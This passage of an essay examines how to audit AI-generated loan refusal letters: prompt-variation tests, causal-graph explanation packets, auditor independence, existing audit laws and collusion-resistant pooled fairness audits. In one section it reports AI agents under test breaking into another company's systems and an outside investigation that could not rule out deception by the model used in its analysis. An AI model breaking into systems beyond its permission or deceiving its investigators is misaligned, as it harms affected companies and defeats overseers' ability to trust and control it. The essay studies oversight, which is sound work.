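One rerun is often not enough, because the same language model can give different answers and explanations for identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, dealt with this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, 26 of 30 responses misdescribed what a piece of code did. After they renamed two misleading labels in the code, only 1 of 30 responses made that mistake.

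A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2, so investigating a random sample of 300 letters each month would cost the operator at most $600. Thirty responses per version are enough to detect a large effect, but the measured difference can easily be off by 25 percentage points. To find an effect as small as the 3.7 points for religion, the program would have to compare thousands of applications. It could therefore show that Anna's district decided her case if the effect was strong, but it could detect a slight bias only by comparing many applicants.

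Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped the agent predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. An operator with permission to run the model can check this without access to its internals, by changing the prompt and comparing the outputs.

Comparing a model's written explanation with SHAP values gives weaker evidence. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three language models stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. For one of them, SHAP values showed the opposite effect at high ratios. The mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but SHAP is only one of several possible accounts of the model's decisions.

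These checks show which changes alter the decision and whether the letter names them, which is what an applicant needs to rely on the letter. They do not establish that the letter describes the computation that took place. A lender could make these checks easier by letting an ordinary credit model decide and using the language model only to put a verified list of reasons into words.

### Signing explanations tied to a causal model

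Changing Anna's district and rerunning the model shows that the district affects the decision, but not whether it should. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders settle this question before using a model. The lender would publish a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which factors affect which others, and label each route from a protected characteristic to the decision as allowed or forbidden. For example, a lender might allow gender to affect a decision through credit history but forbid any direct effect.

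Each decision then comes with a signed packet containing the prediction, the influence of each route, what would have changed the result, and a hash of the graph. The packets go into a Merkle tree, so the lender could not change its causal explanation later without being detected.

The proposal also defines a "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if their protected characteristic changed but could affect the decision only through forbidden routes. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on synthetic applicants modelled on published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The rate was 0.430 (860 of the 2,000 test applicants) when they built direct discrimination against women into the data, and zero when gender acted only through allowed routes. Comparisons of approval rates could not distinguish allowed routes from forbidden ones.

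The result depends heavily on the graph. Leaving out the direct arrow from gender to the decision lowered the measured rate from 0.430 to 0.012, although the discrimination was still there. Adding an unnecessary arrow raised the rate only to 0.445. A lender that wanted a low rate would therefore benefit from a graph with too few arrows.

Drawing an accurate causal graph is hard even for an honest lender. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which also deals with credit decisions, notes this difficulty and compares similar applicants instead. The two experts who drew the graph for Kareem and Çeliktaş did not fully agree on which arrows belonged in it, and they agreed less on which arrows to allow.

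The scheme also assumes that whoever issues the packets is honest, and Kareem and Çeliktaş leave verifiable computation to future work. The auditing program could partly address this by proving which model ran and recalculating the influence of each route, but it could not prove from the lender's data alone that the arrows match the real world.

In Anna's case, the result would depend on how the lender labelled the route from ethnicity through district to refusal. If the lender marked that route as allowed and the graph contained no forbidden route, the harm rate for ethnicity would be zero, however many people from her district the lender refused. The published graph would at least show that choice, so a regulator could reject it before the first decision.

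## Who runs the auditing program and what makes it trustworthy

Secure software can show that the auditing program ran as approved, but people decide what to approve. The operator keeps the list of permitted software, issues the random seeds, chooses the canaries and sets the largest acceptable fairness gap. It could raise that limit from 5 percentage points to 10, pass the canaries to the lender, or release an update that no longer checks whether the letters omit influential inputs. The hardware would attest to the weaker version as reliably as it did to the old one. If the lender also pays the operator and can cancel the contract with a month's notice, the operator has good reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

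*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares how audits work in finance, environmental protection, food safety, health care and other fields, mainly in the United States. It concludes that an audit may be no different in practice from self-assessment if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and faces few consequences afterwards. Hardly any of this evidence comes from software audits, but it concerns how auditors behave towards clients, which probably changes little when the auditor uses a program.

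### Choosing and paying the operator

Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Its fear of losing such a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 the United States responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors.

Research that Raji and colleagues review suggests that auditors in different fields are less strict when they want the client's business. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who had shown interest in buying their other services. Vehicle testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the emissions standard, and car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones.

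In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they inspected. The change in funding seems to have helped, but it may not explain the whole improvement, because the trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors or that a central fund pay them.

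A levy could supply such a fund. If running the program for the lender cost €300,000 a year, a levy of €2.50 on each of the lender's 120,000 annual decisions would cover it. The lender would still pay, but it could not withhold the fee after a bad report.

A long relationship with a company can also make an auditor less independent. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. However, a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results. Replacing the operator of an auditing program would also mean handing over the log and its keys, and someone could use the handover to remove embarrassing records. It seems safer to rotate the staff who review the findings. If a handover is unavoidable, the new operator should check the log it receives against previously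 published roots.

### Guaranteed access and published standards

An auditing operator that depends on companies' goodwill can lose its access at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Partial access can also make an audit misleading. When the hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation of only one job assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits found that they missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand.

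The law should therefore give the operator the right to see every decision and run test queries without asking the lender's permission each time. This need not expose the model. For example, the US standards institute NIST tests commercial face recognition systems through a special interface that lets companies protect their models.

Operators need written standards to reach the same verdict on the same letter. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review improved their consistency. A narrow standard is easier to apply than a broad one, so Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether a system breaks a particular law instead of whether it is biased. A standard for the lender might require each letter to name every input that alone could have reversed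 the decision. If standards are extremely detailed, however, auditors may stop looking for anything that is not on the list.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing advanced AI is premature. She argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for loans, because the claim that payments of €580 would have got Anna the loan is precise and anyone who can run the model can test it. But the objection still applies to the choice of explanation method, since experts have not agreed on which to use.

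### Reporting, secrets and liability

Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants. The PCAOB rewards improvement by not publishing the defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm corrects them within 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its medical device reviews after removing confidential material.

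The harder problem is who decides what counts as confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would expose trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of new evaluators, while OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. The fear is reasonable, but a company with the final say could also remove passages that are merely embarrassing. A regulator or court should settle such disputes, as it already must when a company in the European Union withholds part of an explanation as a trade secret.

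*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case that shows what readers can miss when a company's full report is private. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private report and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and readers learned this only because it could publish the comparison.

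A duty to report problems also needs a clear trigger. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that it did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. A lending law that required reports of "serious discrimination" would invite similar arguments. A numerical threshold, such as 50 letters failing a check in one month, would be harder to dispute.

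Operators need some legal protection to report freely. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. This protection should not cover an operator that sells the lender's data to a competitor. Raji and colleagues suggest withdrawing the credentials of an operator that does this. Careless work should have consequences too. The FDA can withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that certified a food supplier if the supplier later caused an outbreak of illness. Anna is in a weaker position than the lender because she has no contract with the operator. The law would have to specify whether she can claim compensation when the operator negligently approves a false letter.

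### Inspecting the operator

The PCAOB also inspects auditors' work. One study found that auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, most of which audited foreign companies. Another found that PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

The evidence for strict licensing is weaker. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors. They combine it with a public oversight board that could discipline auditors, require them to rotate and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

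Such a board could test the auditing program by inserting, say, 100 letters with reasons it knows to be false and counting how many the program flags. A program that missed 5% of false letters would have a 0.6% chance of catching all 100. The board should also keep its own copies of the log's roots and co-sign every software update, so that the operator cannot quietly weaken a check. If someone switches the program off, the board and the public should learn of it at once.

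### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

A favourable report can discourage scrutiny of matters it did not cover. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties organisation's method. This claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected images of people's faces. HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. If Anna's letter were stamped "independently verified", she might not contest the decision, even if the program had checked only that her debts mattered and not whether her district did.

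Imperfect audits have still exposed real harm. Repeated outside audits found that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said this would stop. NIST did not examine demographic differences in its face recognition tests until outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

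In these examples, people outside the companies exposed the harm, whereas the companies commissioned or exploited the audits that misled people. The reply is therefore a good argument for limited audits by independent people, but not for audits that a company controls. The operator can reduce the danger of false assurance by stating exactly what it checked, for example, "The figure of €580 is correct, but we did not test for reasons missing from this letter."

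### What existing audit laws have produced

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the lender needed a similar audit, approval rates of 40% and 50% for two groups would give the first group a ratio of 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under discrimination law.

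The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the review, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised how the city department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The staff made 13 recommendations.

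The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Candidates who do not know that software assessed them are unlikely to complain. An auditing duty for lenders would have the same weakness if it relied on lenders to identify themselves. The regulator would do better to start from a list of licensed lenders and ask each one how it makes decisions.

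The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter about the audit itself. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Raji and colleagues criticised the original proposal for calling auditors independent even though the platform chose and paid them. The final law keeps that arrangement but adds several safeguards:

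- The auditor may not sell the platform related services for 12 months before or after the audit.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

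Platforms published their first reports in late 2024. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, so enforcement depends on the European Commission, which can also investigate platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. For lenders, Article 37 would be a good model for access and publication but a poor one for choosing and paying the auditor.

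### An investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a third-party assessment of the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the assessment.

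- **Time.** Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.
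- **Access.** The researchers could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use that model either.
- **Publication.** The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

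The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require much broader access. Its researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, they spoke in some depth with nine researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

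METR took no payment, as is its policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. Much of its analysis therefore relied on a model made by the company under investigation, and instances of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by the model.

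It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced how they drafted and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that auditors can feel pressure from a company even when it doesn't pay them.

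During the investigation, the researchers criticised the first set of about 285 transcripts as incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger one. To test the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether it included the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

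Their access grew because OpenAI agreed to expand it, and OpenAI could have refused. A lender with the same powers could allow questions about debts and employment, refuse questions about districts, and still truthfully say that it had cooperated with an independent investigation.

### Who could be the operator

A **regulator** does not need the lender's business, and it can legally demand information and impose fines. No other candidate has all three advantages. But it may lack the staff and expertise to use its powers, as New York's experience suggests. Raji and colleagues also note that the FDA has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical devices that use AI. A regulator that ran the program itself would also need someone else to inspect its work.

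**Accredited private firms** could hire specialists faster and serve many lenders at once, and the threat of losing accreditation would give them a reason to be careful. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports a similar idea for advanced AI, praising the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that, as introduced, would have created licensed "independent verification organizations". The main objection is that firms compete for clients, and clients prefer lenient auditors. A regulator could remove much of the incentive to be lenient by assigning firms to lenders and paying the firms from the levy.

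Neither the lender nor Anna could dismiss a **court-appointed expert**, like the one in CK's case, and the court could order the lender to disclose what the expert needed. But an expert starts work only after a dispute reaches court, and by then the evidence may be gone, so such experts are better suited to reviewing the program's contested findings than to running it.

A **non-profit** has no shareholders and may have nothing else to sell to the lender. But it needs donors, and people may distrust their aims. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. A lender might similarly regard a consumer organisation as an opponent, which could make its findings easier to dismiss even if they are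 correct.

**Evaluators inside the company** would see the most. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture who will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak to staff. At the lender, an evaluator with this access might hear that managers had chosen to give debt as the reason so that the letters would not mention the district, which no test of the model could reveal.

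The closeness that gives embedded evaluators this access also threatens their independence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so the findings about auditors who sell other services are relevant. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

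The best choice for the lender is probably an accredited firm that the regulator assigns, pays and inspects. Most of the work is routine processing of 10,000 cases a month, which a firm can do more easily than a government department. The regulator would keep the powers that only it has.

### Many auditors instead of one

Several auditors could also test the lender separately and combine their results, so nobody would have to trust any one of them completely. AUDITOPUS, the system in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, works this way. Each auditor has its own confidential test cases and shares only four counts: the cases from each of two groups and the favourable decisions in each group. The auditors then add up these counts.

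Suppose two consumer groups test the lender.

| | Majority applicants approved | Minority applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consumer group | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points |
| Second consumer group | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 points |
| Combined | 70 of 120 (58.3%) | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 16.7 points |

Adding the counts gives a gap of 16.7 points, the same as a single auditor with all 240 cases would have found. Averaging the two gaps would give 10 points.

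The weakness is that nobody can check anyone else's counts. If a third auditor colludes with the lender and invents 40 minority applicants, all approved, the minority approval rate rises to 90 of 160, or 56.3%, and the gap shrinks to 2.1 points. The article shows the same problem in a language model that classified online comments as toxic or harmless. The true gap between comments about Christians and about Muslims was 23 percentage points. When 20 honest auditors pooled their results in a single exchange, two colluding auditors were enough to bring the measured gap within the accepted limit, and a third reversed its direction.

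AUDITOPUS limits this influence by dividing the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries per auditor. It compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same set of cases each time, so its proportions vary only by chance. To keep the combined gap near zero, a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its figures to offset everyone else's. The other auditors notice the inconsistency and give its reports less weight. Common alternatives discard results that differ from the majority's, which could exclude an honest group that happened to work mainly in Anna's district.

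In tests on two datasets with two language models, AUDITOPUS reduced the average error by up to 78% compared with no defence, and by at least 62% compared with the alternatives. When 23% of the auditors were dishonest, its estimates were off by 2 to 5 percentage points, while the alternatives were off by up to 26. Even with 49% dishonest, it never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict, but AUDITOPUS still at least halved the error on these models.

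These results depend on generous assumptions. The dishonest auditors did not coordinate, although a lender that recruited several could easily arrange it. They also kept adapting their false reports. An auditor that lied consistently from the start might escape notice, though among 20 honest auditors it would supply less than 5% of the cases. To keep the lender from joining under many names, someone also has to approve the members, so the problem of selecting auditors remains.

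AUDITOPUS measures differences between groups, so Anna could not use it to check whether her letter was accurate. The number of honest auditors required also depends on the task. Auditing approval rates requires many honest auditors because each has to trust the others' counts. One is enough to expose a rewritten log, because anyone can verify two conflicting roots that carry the operator's signature. The lender could therefore have one operator for its log and letters, while several other bodies keep copies of the roots and run their own fairness tests.
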